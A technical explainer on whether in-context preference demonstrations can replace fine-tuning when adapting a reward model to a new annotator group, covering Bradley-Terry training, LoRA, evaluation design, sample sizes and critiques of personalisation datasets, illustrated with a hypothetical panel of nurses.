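# In-context demonstrations versus fine-tuning for adapting a reward model to new annotators

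## Reward models, annotator populations and two ways to adapt

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to prompts, giving higher scores to answers people prefer. Developers of AI assistants use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also use the scores to pick the best of several finished answers. In both cases, the reward model replaces human readers, who could not grade every answer a language model produces during training.

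A reward model's scores depend on whose choices the developer collected. Developers usually train one model on the combined choices of one set of annotators, often hired crowdworkers. The annotator population is the group of people whose preferences the reward model should predict. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that the training data should reflect the preferences of the final system's intended audience, which can be extremely broad. Eventually the same model has to serve an audience that its annotators did not represent. The developer can then put some of the new people's judgements into the model's input as examples, or train the model further on those judgements, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The question here is whether examples in the input, which are much quicker to set up, can replace further training.

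### How a model learns scores from choices

The raw material is a comparison: an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, the formula becomes

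P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the two scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of +1 gives 73% and a gap of +3 gives 95%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score does not change the predictions, because only the differences between scores matter.

Training looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison this amounts to minimising the loss

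loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer one point higher, the loss is 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores towards the annotator's order. According to the textbook, developers usually make only one pass through the data, because more passes lead to overfitting, where the model memorises its training comparisons and does worse on new ones.

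The standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer at the end. The network takes the prompt and one answer as input, and the extra layer turns the internal vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. *RRC* (2026) calls this type discriminative, in contrast to generative reward models, which produce their judgement as text.

The simplest generative reward model is a prompted judge (also called LLM-as-a-judge), an ordinary language model instructed to compare two answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls it the most common generative type. A well-known judging prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh factors such as accuracy and depth, and finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie. It also instructs the model to ignore the answers' length. This is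 a sensible guard against padding, but it is the wrong instruction for the annotators who do care about length.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates critique-based judges, which give written feedback, from probability-based judges, which derive a score from the model's prediction of a label token. If a judge gives the token "A" a probability of 73% and "B" 27%, the logarithm of their ratio is 1.0. This corresponds to the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the same arithmetic works for probability-based judges and Bradley-Terry reward models.

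It is not settled whether generative or scalar reward models predict people's judgements better. The textbook reports that generative models tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks, whereas *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that they generalise more robustly to unfamiliar datasets. Both claims may be true, but neither is about unfamiliar annotators. Testing a model on a new dataset labelled by the same sort of people does not show how well it predicts the judgements of different people.

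A standard scalar reward model is trained only on inputs that contain one prompt and one answer, so it has not learned to use a list of a new annotator's earlier choices. A prompted judge accepts any text, so the list can be included in its prompt.

### A panel of nurses

Suppose a company has trained a reward model on the choices of general crowdworkers and now wants an assistant for a health advice line. The new annotators are a panel of nurses, who prefer shorter and more cautious answers. A caller asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. Answer A explains the interaction in four paragraphs and suggests a dose. Answer B tells the caller in two sentences to check with a pharmacist first.

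The existing model gives A a score of 2.3 and B a score of 1.3. This gap of +1.0 predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time, which we assume is correct for the crowdworkers. The nurses choose A only 38% of the time. To match them, the gap must be about −0.5, since sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.38. The adapted model must therefore lower the gap by 1.5 points and score B higher than A.

Lowering every answer's score by the same amount would not change any comparison, because the constant cancels. The model has to lower A relative to B, and make the same kind of change in thousands of other comparisons where length and caution favor one answer and detail favors the other. It should also keep its existing preferences where nurses and crowdworkers agree, for instance when one answer contains a plain factual error. The developer has only a small sample of the nurses' choices to train the model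 on, and the sample may well stay small, because hiring raters with the expertise to judge long answers is notoriously hard, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*.

### Demonstrations in the input

A demonstration is a prompt with two answers and a label marking which one the annotator preferred, placed in the model's input. For the nurses, the developer might paste thirty of their labelled comparisons before the ibuprofen question and its two answers, then ask the model which answer the same nurses would choose. This relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the input without training, so the weights stay the same. In-context adaptation uses this ability to change a model's preference judgements.

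How can fixed weights give a new judgement? The same computation runs on a different input, and the examples are part of that input. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a stripped-down transformer (the network type behind current language models) with a single layer, for which one can write the answer down. The predicted gap for the new comparison is an average over the demonstrations:

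gap = average of (label × similarity to the new comparison).

The label is +1 if the annotator chose the first answer and −1 otherwise. The similarity compares how the two answers differ in the demonstration with how they differ in the new case, using weights learned beforehand.

Suppose there are only two features, length and caution. With the learned weights, the similarity between two comparisons is found by multiplying their differences feature by feature, adding the products and halving the result. Answer A is one unit longer than B and one unit less cautious. In one demonstration, the first answer was one unit longer and equally cautious, and the nurse rejected it. The similarity is +0.5 and the label is −1, so this demonstration contributes −0.5. In another, the first answer was one unit more cautious and equally long, and the nurse chose it. The similarity is −0.5 and the label is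 +1, so this one also contributes −0.5. The average is −0.5, which gives a predicted preference for A of 38%.

The formula greatly simplifies how a real language model works. With no demonstrations it gives a gap of 0, whereas a real judge already has preferences that the demonstrations have to overcome. But it shows that a model's judgements can change without any change to its weights, provided the model can compare the new case with the demonstrations and takes their labels into account.

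In-context demonstrations require no training run, and only some text has to be stored for each panel. However, they add computation to every judgement. If a demonstration takes 600 tokens, thirty of them add 18,000 tokens to each judgement, and an RLHF run that needs 100,000 judgements has to process 1.8 billion extra tokens. A server can avoid much of this computation by processing the shared examples once and keeping the intermediate results in memory. The input length is also limited, which restricts how many labels the model can use. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists both the fixed context length and the added computation as the main limits of prompting methods.

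### Fine-tuning on the new labels

Fine-tuning means changing some or all of a model's weights by training on the new annotators' labels. The developer starts with the existing reward model and continues minimising the same loss, now on the nurses' comparisons. In the ibuprofen example, if many nurses have judged the comparison, the slope of the average loss with respect to the gap is the predicted share for A minus the observed share, which is initially 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35. Because the slope is positive, training lowers the gap until it reaches −0.5, where the predicted and observed shares match. In practice, each nurse judges different comparisons and the weights have to fit them all at once, so no single gap reaches its target exactly.

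Training all the weights gives the most freedom to adapt the model but needs the most memory. The hardware must hold the weights, along with gradients and the optimiser's running averages for each weight. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that this takes roughly ten times as many accelerators as running the model. It also produces a full copy of the model for every panel.

A low-rank adapter avoids most of this. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze each original weight matrix W and trained only a correction to it, BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,500 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original, and training then adjusts it to fit the labels. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut training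 memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing the original model and a hundred adapters would take 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies.

Once trained, the correction can be added into W, and the model then runs as fast as before. But Hu and colleagues note that a model merged this way cannot easily handle requests for different adapters in the same batch. Servers can instead keep many adapters separate alongside one base model.

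Thinking Machines found that the adapter matched the quality of full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when applied to all the layers. Those experiments used instruction-following, reasoning and mathematics data, not preference labels, so it is reasonable to expect the same result for the nurses, but the experiments don't confirm it.

Fine-tuning takes the least compute and storage when it trains only the last layer. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, did this for 500 simulated users of a reward model with 2 billion weights. Each user needed only 1,024 coefficients, about 4 kilobytes, and fitting them is a logistic regression, a standard problem with no bad local optima. They write that fine-tuning all 2 billion weights 500 times would have been infeasible. But a new last layer can only reweight what the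 frozen network already computes, so if nothing in the network's final vector tracks caution, no number of labels from new annotators will add it.

Adapting a reward model to new annotators takes far fewer labels than the original training. Barreto and colleagues trained on about 60,000 comparisons, then adapted to each new user with between 10 and 90. Sun and colleagues list repeated data collection among the drawbacks of retraining for each new group, but annotators must also provide the labels for in-context demonstrations. A nurse has to read two answers and choose one whether the developer uses that choice for fine-tuning or as a demonstration.

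### One nurse, like-minded nurses, or the whole panel

I have not yet said what "the nurses choose A 38% of the time" means, and the literature on new annotators is not consistent about it. If the target is one person, it means that her own choices vary, and that she would pick the longer answer in 38% of many pairs like this one. Barreto and colleagues study this single-person case. They describe the usual reward model as assuming a single user whose preferences equal the population's average.

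Sun and colleagues define a "human type" as a group of people who share a reward model. If the nurses were a type, they would all waver in the same way, so their labels would be interchangeable. A method that works for one person would then work for the whole type, and thirty nurses can supply labels faster than one. Xie and colleagues give a practical reason for grouping users, which is that a single person rarely provides enough feedback to learn from.

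A real panel is a population whose members may differ. For example, 38 nurses in 100 might choose A every time while the other 62 choose B every time. The Bradley-Terry gap is still −0.5, but now two demonstrations from different nurses can contradict each other outright, and no answer suits everybody. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) address this kind of target in *Group Preference Optimization*, where they try to predict what share of survey respondents gave each answer in each of 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries. However, they use "group" for any collection of agents, including individual personas, so readers can't tell from the word alone which target a result is about.

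A method's success with single users therefore does not show that it would work for the panel. Most of the available experiments adapt a reward model to individuals, many of whom are simulated. In the 500-user experiment by Barreto and colleagues, each user was a list of likes and dislikes over 13 text properties, such as answer length and the proportion of adverbs.

Whether demonstrations can replace fine-tuning for the nurses depends on whether a model given their labels in its input predicts the panel's remaining choices as well as a model trained on the same labels. A developer can also combine the two routes by training a model once, on many other groups, to use demonstrations (meta-training). Zhao and colleagues built such a hybrid, a small transformer beside the language model, which adapts to a new group from a few examples without changing its weights further. The nurses would then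 need no training run of their own, but somebody must first have collected preferences from enough other groups to train the transformer.

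## What would count as replacing fine-tuning

A developer who has collected labels from the nurses can only judge an adapted model on labels that weren't used to adapt it. Held-out agreement is the share of comparisons with these held-out labels on which the model picks the same answer as the annotator. A scalar reward model picks an answer by giving it the higher score, and a prompted judge picks one by naming it. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls this reward-model ranking accuracy and describes it as the standard measure in research on personal preferences.

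Held-out agreement measures only which answer a model scores higher, not by how much. In the ibuprofen example, the nurses choose answer A 38% of the time, so a model with a score gap of −0.5 and a model with a gap of −5 both agree with 62% of their choices. But a gap of −5 implies that nurses choose A less than 1% of the time, far below the actual 38%. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores are usable in RLHF, which depends on their numerical values.

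### New prompts, new annotators, a new population

An agreement figure means little unless we know what the model saw before the test. In the easiest case, the model has already learned from other labels by the same annotators, and only the prompts are new. New pairs of answers to old prompts aren't enough. If a nurse ranked three answers to one question, and the model has seen that she prefers A to B and B to C, it can infer that she prefers A to C without learning anything about how nurses judge answers.

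Predicting new annotators from a known population is harder. The developer trains the model on some members of the population, then gives it a few labels from other members and tests it on those members' remaining choices. Rezk and colleagues did this with 1,232 training users and 139 new ones from PRISM, a dataset of chat users' ratings. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) also split its training and test sets by user rather than by comparison.

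The hardest test is adapting to a population with no members in the training data. Nurses are such a population here, because the existing reward model was trained only on crowdworkers. A model that has learned how chat users differ may adapt quickly to another chat user, who probably differs in the same ways. But nurses may care about something on which the crowdworkers never differed, such as whether an answer includes a dose.

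Adapting to a panel differs from adapting to individual users because the assistant will also serve nurses who never labelled anything. The developer should therefore keep some nurses out of the adaptation set entirely and test the model on their labels. Otherwise a good result may only mean that the model has learned the habits of the thirty nurses whose labels are in its prompt.

### The replacement criterion

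Demonstrations can replace fine-tuning if, with the same base model and the same labels from the new annotators, their agreement with those annotators on held-out examples is lower than fine-tuning's by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It is stricter than requiring "no significant difference", which almost any two methods will satisfy if the sample is small enough.

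The condition about labels is easy to break. Ryan and colleagues compared prompted judges with fine-tuned reward models built on the same Llama models. But their standard fine-tuned model trained on every comparison outside the test users' target sets, while a judge had only the test user's own labels, often 5 to 15. That comparison is fair for a developer who has that many comparisons to train on, but it mixes the effect of changing the weights with the effect of having far more data. Labels used to choose the demonstrations count too. The method Ryan and colleagues propose tries ten candidate sets of demonstrations per user and keeps the set that works best on some of that user's other labels.

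A fair comparison would use the same base model for both methods. A 70-billion-parameter judge with demonstrations may well beat a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter reward model, but the difference in size could explain this. Similarly, if the in-context model was meta-trained on hundreds of other groups, the fine-tuned model should start from a reward model trained on those groups as well.

The margin has to be small compared with what fine-tuning gains. Suppose the unadapted reward model agrees with the nurses on 60% of comparisons and the fine-tuned one on 64%. With a margin of 5 points, a model that ignored its demonstrations would pass. With a margin of 2 points, a model would have to keep at least half of the gain to pass.

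### The floor and the ceiling

The floor is the agreement a developer gets without any labels from the new annotators. It can be set by the unadapted reward model, which the developer already has, or by a hypothetical model that always picks the majority's answer. The 50% agreement from random guessing is usually too low a floor, because people share many preferences and a model can do well on new annotators just by picking what nearly everybody likes.

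The ceiling is below 100% because people do not always agree with themselves. Suppose a nurse has a stable preference in every comparison, and each label she gives matches it with probability a. If she labels the same comparison twice, the two labels agree when both match her stable preference or both miss it:

repeat agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

With a = 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. So a nurse who repeats her own choice 82% of the time gives labels that match her stable preferences 90% of the time. A model that predicted those preferences perfectly would match only 90% of her labels.

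This calculation assumes that every comparison is equally hard for her. If she is instead certain about 64% of them and guesses at random on the other 36%, her repeat agreement is again 82% (0.64 + 0.18), but no model can agree with more than 82% of her labels. Under any mix of easy and hard comparisons, 82% repeat agreement means the ceiling is between 82% and 90%. Leaving a few weeks between the two sittings also helps, since a nurse who remembers her first answer will look more consistent than she is.

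In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a floor and a ceiling of this kind. They define the "room for personalization" as the gap between the performance of a non-personalised reward model and the consistency of the individual's own choices. They had no repeated labels to measure consistency, but they suggest that it probably does not exceed 0.9 in people, by analogy with survey research, where a reliability coefficient of 0.7 to 0.9 is considered desirable. This is only a rough guide, because a reliability coefficient is not the share of choices that people repeat. If people did repeat 90% of their choices, the ceiling would lie between 90% and 95%.

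When the target is a panel, disagreement between its members further lowers the highest agreement a model can reach. If the panel splits 62 to 38, a model that gives one verdict for everybody can match at most 62% of the labels, however consistent each nurse is.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose the developer tests a model on 200 comparisons and finds 65% agreement. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 3.4 points, so the 95% interval is 65% ± 6.6 points, or about 58% to 72%. A test of this size can show that a model beats guessing, but it can't detect a 2-point difference reliably.

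Running both methods on the same comparisons helps, because only the comparisons on which their verdicts differ affect the difference in agreement. If they differ on 20% of comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2 / n). For the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval to lie within 2 points of the observed difference, n must be at least 0.2 × (1.645 / 0.02)², or roughly 1,350 comparisons. With that many, if the two methods are equally good, demonstrations will still fail the criterion in about half of all tests because they come out slightly behind by chance. An 80% chance of passing takes about 3,100 comparisons.

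These figures treat the comparisons as independent, but those labeled by the same nurse are not, because some nurses will suit one method better than the other. Thirty nurses who label 45 comparisons each produce 1,350 comparisons. If the correlation within each nurse's results is just 0.05, these carry as much information about nurses in general as 420 independent comparisons. More nurses would help more than more labels from each.

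Published results often fall short of these numbers. Ryan and colleagues report margins of error for their prompted judges of about ±4 points on one of their two datasets and ±1.2 points on the other. The main PRISM results of Rezk and colleagues use only one comparison from each of the 139 new users, because part of their evaluation was expensive to run. Their non-personalised reward model scored 77.9% on those comparisons and 64.5% on all the new users' test comparisons. The margin of error with 139 comparisons is about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 13-point drop, and the single comparisons were probably easier than the rest. The non-personalised model ranked first on both sets, but 77.9% is much too high an estimate of the agreement to expect.

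### Which labels come from people

Most of the evidence comes from a small set of datasets, and in many of them no person chose between the answers.

| Dataset | Annotators | How the labels arose |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | Workers comparing summaries of Reddit posts | Human choices |
| PRISM (filtered) | 723 chat users from around the world | Human ratings, turned into comparisons |
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 131 chat users | Human choices |
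| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with preset tastes | Simulated |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users, as many as one wants | Simulated from reward-model scores |
| UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | Two or four simulated groups | Simulated from quality ratings |
| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 people with one question each | A model wrote each pair to fit or violate the person's criteria, and human checkers rated it |

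Reddit TL;DR records which worker gave each label, and Dong and colleagues kept the five workers who had labelled the most. Each person therefore has many human labels, but only for one narrow task.

The other two human datasets are closer to ordinary use of an assistant. PRISM's participants each held five or six conversations with various language models, focused on values and controversial topics, and rated the answers from 1 to 100. In Chatbot Arena, visitors asked whatever they liked and chose between two anonymous models. Ryan and colleagues filtered both sets, keeping only users with at least five comparisons, questions that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. About 1% of the 13,383 Arena users remained. The median user had 7 comparisons in Arena and 22 in PRISM.

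The last filter makes an unadapted judge's accuracy artificially low. Ryan and colleagues removed the pairs on which the judges agreed, which included most of the easy ones. An unadapted 70-billion-parameter Llama judge then agreed with only 57% of the Arena choices and 54% of the PRISM choices. An unadapted judge would probably do better on everyday questions, leaving less for demonstrations or fine-tuning to add.

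Some results reported for PRISM are based on simulated users. Rezk and colleagues examined the version of the dataset used for PReF, a method that learns features shared across users, and found that GPT-4o-mini had generated the preferences by role-playing the participants from descriptions. That version contains 1,809 distinct comparisons, each judged by exactly 50 simulated users, whereas in the real data hardly any two people saw the same answers.

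Simulated users are easy to create, and their true preferences are known exactly. P-SOUPS gives each user one of two opposite preferences on each of expertise, informativeness and style. For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) collected eight strong answers to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights and prefers the answer with the highest weighted sum of scores. This design favours methods that fit a weighted sum of learned features, because such a sum exactly describes these users' preferences. On multiple-choice opinion questions, the simulated users' answers were about as close to those of the US public as the answers of some large demographic groups were. However, Zollo and colleagues do not claim that the simulation closely depicts human behaviour, and answering opinion questions is very different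 from choosing between two chat answers.

The UltraFeedback-based sets come from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024). UltraFeedback is a collection of answers with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user belongs to a group that judges answers by only one of these ratings. As *CoPL* (2025) explains, UF-P-2 uses two of the ratings and drops every pair of answers on which the two groups agree, while UF-P-4 uses all four and drops only the pairs on which all four groups agree.

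This makes UF-P-2 an unusual test. The groups disagree on every pair, so a model that cannot tell them apart scores 50% on average across the two. A model that can recognize the two qualities can identify the user's group from a single label, and the group determines every other label. A large gain from a few demonstrations on UF-P-2 therefore shows that a model can tell two known types of user apart. It is weak evidence about the nurses, who agree with the crowdworkers on many pairs and are not labelled as one of two types.

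In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took questions from real users, along with the criteria each user wanted the answer to meet, and had a language model write one answer that followed the criteria and one that avoided them. Human checkers rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 on the user's criteria and the second about 1.5. Each user contributes only one question, so the benchmark has no earlier choices to use as demonstrations and doesn't test them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, scored at most 75.9% in any of three subject areas without information about the user, and 98% to 99% when given the criteria.

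Those two figures illustrate how high the floor can be even for preferences that look personal. Ma and colleagues attribute the 76% to an overlap between personal criteria and general good sense. General quality may also contribute, since the checkers rated the rejected answers about half a point less helpful. When Ma and colleagues pasted ten of the user's earlier posts into the input of general reward models, accuracy fell. It recovered when a separately trained model first turned the posts into criteria. But posts are not comparisons, so this result is not evidence that labelled demonstrations would also lower accuracy.

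### How much room the datasets leave

Dong and colleagues measured how much the users in three of these datasets disagree. They counted the comparisons on which any user disagreed with the majority and those on which at least 30% did. They also calculated how often the majority's choice matched each user's own.

| | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the analysis | 5 human | 8 simulated | 6 simulated |
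| Comparisons with any disagreement | 49% | 87% | 100% |
| Comparisons with at least 30% dissent | 27% | 16% | 98% |
| Majority's match with each user | 81–87% | 33–93% | 51–59% |

On TL;DR, a perfect predictor of the majority would agree with each worker at least 81% of the time. Learning about the individual could therefore add at most 13 to 19 points, depending on the worker, and workers' inconsistency lowers that limit. If inconsistency caps accuracy at 90%, the possible gain is only 3 to 9 points. The majority figures are also somewhat inflated, because each worker's vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would each match the majority of the five 69% of the time.

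Real reward models fall well short of that majority. One that Dong and colleagues trained on the pooled TL;DR labels reached 64%, so most of its errors must concern what workers in general prefer rather than how one worker differs from the others. A method that gains 5 points on TL;DR may therefore have become better at judging summaries in general. To find out, a developer would have to check whether another worker's labels would have helped just as much.

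In PersonalLLM, by contrast, only one or two of the eight simulated users disagree with the rest on 71% of comparisons. For the user who agrees with the majority 93% of the time, personalisation can add at most 7 points. For the user who agrees with it only 33% of the time, the pooled reward model did hardly better than the majority, at 35%. An average over the eight users would hide this difference, so Dong and colleagues also report results for each user. On P-SOUPS, the majority is almost useless as a guide because the users were built to oppose each other. Real annotators rarely split like that, so gains on P-SOUPS probably overstate what adaptation would achieve for them.

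Before choosing a method, the company can check how often the existing reward model agrees with a few hundred of the nurses' labels, and ask the nurses to label some of the same comparisons again a few weeks later. If the model already agrees with 75% of the labels, and how often the nurses repeat their own labels suggests a ceiling of around 80%, either method can raise agreement by only about 5 points.

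### Whether higher agreement gives better answers

A reward model is meant to help produce better answers, but higher held-out agreement may not lead to them. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding, in which a language model proposes likely next tokens and the reward model's scores help choose among them. They built a dataset from researchers' abstracts and titles so they could compare each generated title with the researcher's own, using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words.

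A non-personalised reward model ranked 85.0% of the held-out pairs correctly, compared with 65.6% for a personalised one called LoRE. When each guided the same 3-billion-parameter language model, the titles it generated scored 45.14 on ROUGE-1 in both cases. A variant of LoRE with the same 85.0% accuracy averaged 39.7, with large swings between runs. Across all the methods, accuracy had a slightly negative rank correlation with title quality.

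This is a real warning, but the experiment has two weaknesses. Without any reward model, the language model scored 44.86, so guidance by either of the first two reward models changed the result by less than 0.3 points. When guidance has so little effect, good and bad reward models will produce similar results. Decoding of this kind also requires the reward model to score unfinished text, which Rezk and colleagues acknowledge is a known source of error. RLHF and picking the best of several answers both use scores for finished answers.

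Ma and colleagues tested those two uses with six scalar reward models. They ranked the models by accuracy on their benchmark and by how well the resulting answers met the users' criteria, as judged by a larger language model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.26 for picking the best of 16 answers and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues call benchmark accuracy a "faithful predictor" of performance in practice, which is far too strong, since correlations this size easily arise by chance with six models. The least accurate model produced the second-best answers in both settings.

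Held-out agreement is the right measure of whether demonstrations predict the nurses' choices as well as fine-tuning does. But if the two methods tie, the developer still has to train or run the assistant with each reward model and have nurses compare the answers.

Rezk and colleagues also recommend in-context learning over personalised reward models, but for generating titles rather than ranking them. They put a user's earlier comparisons into the input of the language model that writes the titles, without using a reward model. With a 7-billion-weight model and demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the new abstract, the titles scored 48.9 on ROUGE-1, about 3 points above the best result with a reward model. With a 0.5-billion-weight model, results were worse with demonstrations than without. A title-writing model can imitate the preferred titles in its input, whereas a reward model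 has to use the labels to rank two existing titles. Rezk and colleagues also used the 3-billion-weight title-writing model's own probabilities to rank pairs. With randomly chosen demonstrations in its input, it ranked 75.7% correctly. The non-personalised reward model, fine-tuned from a 0.5-billion-weight model on other users' labels, ranked 85.0% correctly.

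## Demonstrations in the prompt of an unmodified model

The simplest way to use the nurses' labels is to paste them into the prompt of a model the developer already has. An unmodified model is a general language model, such as a commercial chat model used as a judge, that has not been trained to read preference demonstrations.

### The prompt and the verdict

The prompt starts with an instruction, which might tell the model that it will see thirty choices by nurses on a health advice line and should predict their next one. The thirty demonstrations follow, each ending with the letter of the answer the nurse picked. The prompt ends with the ibuprofen question and its two answers, and the model supplies the missing letter.

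Developers often ask the judge for a short explanation followed by the letter, in a fixed format that a program can find. The explanation slows the judge down, and *P-GenRM* (2026), a paper on a generative reward model for individual users, lists this as a drawback compared with models that output a score directly. Developers can also skip the verdict and check which of the two answers the model would be more likely to write after reading the examples.

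Language-model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so researchers often run each comparison twice with the answers swapped. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests judges on pairs of websites, averages the agreement over both orders. If a verdict changes with the order, one run is right and the other wrong, so that comparison contributes 50%. A judge whose verdict changes on 40% of comparisons and is right on 70% of the others scores 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70% = 62%. Agreement close to 50% can therefore mean that the judge mostly responds to position rather than that it has misread the annotator.

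The developer must also decide which labels to include. The simplest method is to pick examples at random. A retrieval system instead finds the past questions most similar to the new one, so a question about ibuprofen would bring up the nurses' choices on other drug interactions. A language model can also summarize the annotator's tastes from the examples, and the developer can add this summary to the prompt or use it in place of the examples.

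### Ten choices from a simulated user

Barreto and colleagues tested random examples on Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024. The annotators were their 500 simulated users, who each liked or disliked each of 13 text properties. For every comparison in the test set, they picked one of these users at random and put ten of that user's labelled comparisons in the prompt. Both models agreed with the users about half the time, no better than guessing. Gemini did about as well with no examples.

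The other methods in the same experiment used reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter language model. The unadapted reward model, trained on the pooled labels of 60 other simulated raters, reached 62.6%. Refitting its last layer to each new user's ten labels gave 62.9%. Two versions with a small nonlinear network on top did worse, at 55.4% and 52.4%. The best method learned 32 reward features from the 60 raters, then fitted only the weights on those features to each new user, and reached 70.5%.

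Fine-tuning beat prompting by 20 points, but most of that gap did not come from the ten labels. Each simulated user had a 70% chance of liking any given property. The reward models had learned this tendency from the 60 raters, while the prompted models had no information about it. That alone put the unadapted reward model more than 12 points ahead. The ten labels added almost nothing when used in prompts or for ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer, and they helped much only in the model that had learned how raters differ.

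The wording of the prompt may also have hurt the chat models. It asks for an "impartial judge" who is "as objective as possible" and introduces the examples as earlier ratings that will help the model understand the task. It does not mention that one person gave all ten ratings or that the model should predict that person's next choice. A model that took these instructions literally would use the examples to learn the format and then give its own opinion.

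Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models fell back on their existing preferences, and that these preferences had little to do with the 13 properties. To check, they created a user who always preferred the answer that GPT-4 had rated more helpful. Gemini agreed with this user 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o reached 63.9% with ten. This supports the second part of their explanation, because the models did much better on a quality they already valued. It is weaker evidence that the models disregard examples in general. A judge already tries to pick the more helpful answer, so ten examples of somebody preferring helpful answers add very little.

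### Were these users too hard to infer?

One could object that nobody would work out from ten pairs of texts that a user likes adverbs and dislikes vowels. Ten two-way labels can indeed distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. A partial guess doesn't help much either. If the 13 properties varied independently and by similar amounts, a judge that correctly applied just the user's taste in length would agree with that user only about 59% of the time.

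The labels did contain usable information, since the reward-feature model performed much better than the unadapted model after using ten of them. But the reward-feature model had already learned which properties mattered from other users who cared about the same 13 properties, while a chat model had to discover them from the ten examples alone.

The objection is sound, and the result provides little evidence about annotators whose tastes a reader could describe. The helpfulness test doesn't provide that evidence either, because it used a taste the judge shared. The nurses fall between the two cases, because their preference for short, cautious answers is easy to describe but conflicts with what a typical judge would choose.

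### A full training set in the prompt

In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) tested preferences that are easier to name and gave the models many more examples. Their ELIP dataset has 100 open-ended questions with four answers each. Its eight simulated users cover every combination of three preferences: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. In a second dataset, DnD, ten fantasy characters each choose among three actions in 129 situations. GPT-4o wrote the answers and actions and made the choices, so again no human annotators took part.

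The prompt contained all of a user's training examples (50 for ELIP and 64 for DnD), and the model answered with the number of the option it predicted the user would pick. In a variant, the model first wrote a description of the user. Thonet and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate reward model for each user on the same examples, starting from the same two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-Mini. The table shows agreement on new questions.

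| | DnD, Llama | DnD, Phi | ELIP, Llama | ELIP, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| All examples in the prompt | 40.9% | 45.5% | 26.8% | 30.0% |
| The same, with a description of the user first | 38.0% | 43.7% | 33.0% | 37.5% |
| Reward model, all weights fine-tuned | 62.6% | 63.9% | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| Reward model, low-rank adapter | 58.8% | 60.2% | 71.0% | 71.4% |

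This comparison comes close to testing the replacement criterion, because both methods used the same base models and labels. Prompting clearly fails the criterion, since even the better prompt in each column scores 18 to 38 points below full fine-tuning, which is more than any reasonable margin would allow.

Thonet and colleagues describe the prompted models as performing near random chance, but this understates some of the results. With its better prompt, Phi scored about 12 points above guessing on both datasets. It is unclear how much of this came from the examples, because the table has no result for the same models without them. On DnD, for example, a model could beat guessing just by avoiding foolish actions.

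The models' results on the training questions are more revealing, because the prompt already contained the same question and the user's choice, so a model only had to find that choice and copy the number. With the plain prompt, Llama did this correctly 52.5% of the time on DnD and 41.9% on ELIP, and Phi 83.3% and 50.3%. Models that can't reliably look up an answer in their own input are unlikely to infer a user's taste from fifty answers. Much of the failure probably comes from small models struggling with long prompts, and it may well shrink in larger models.

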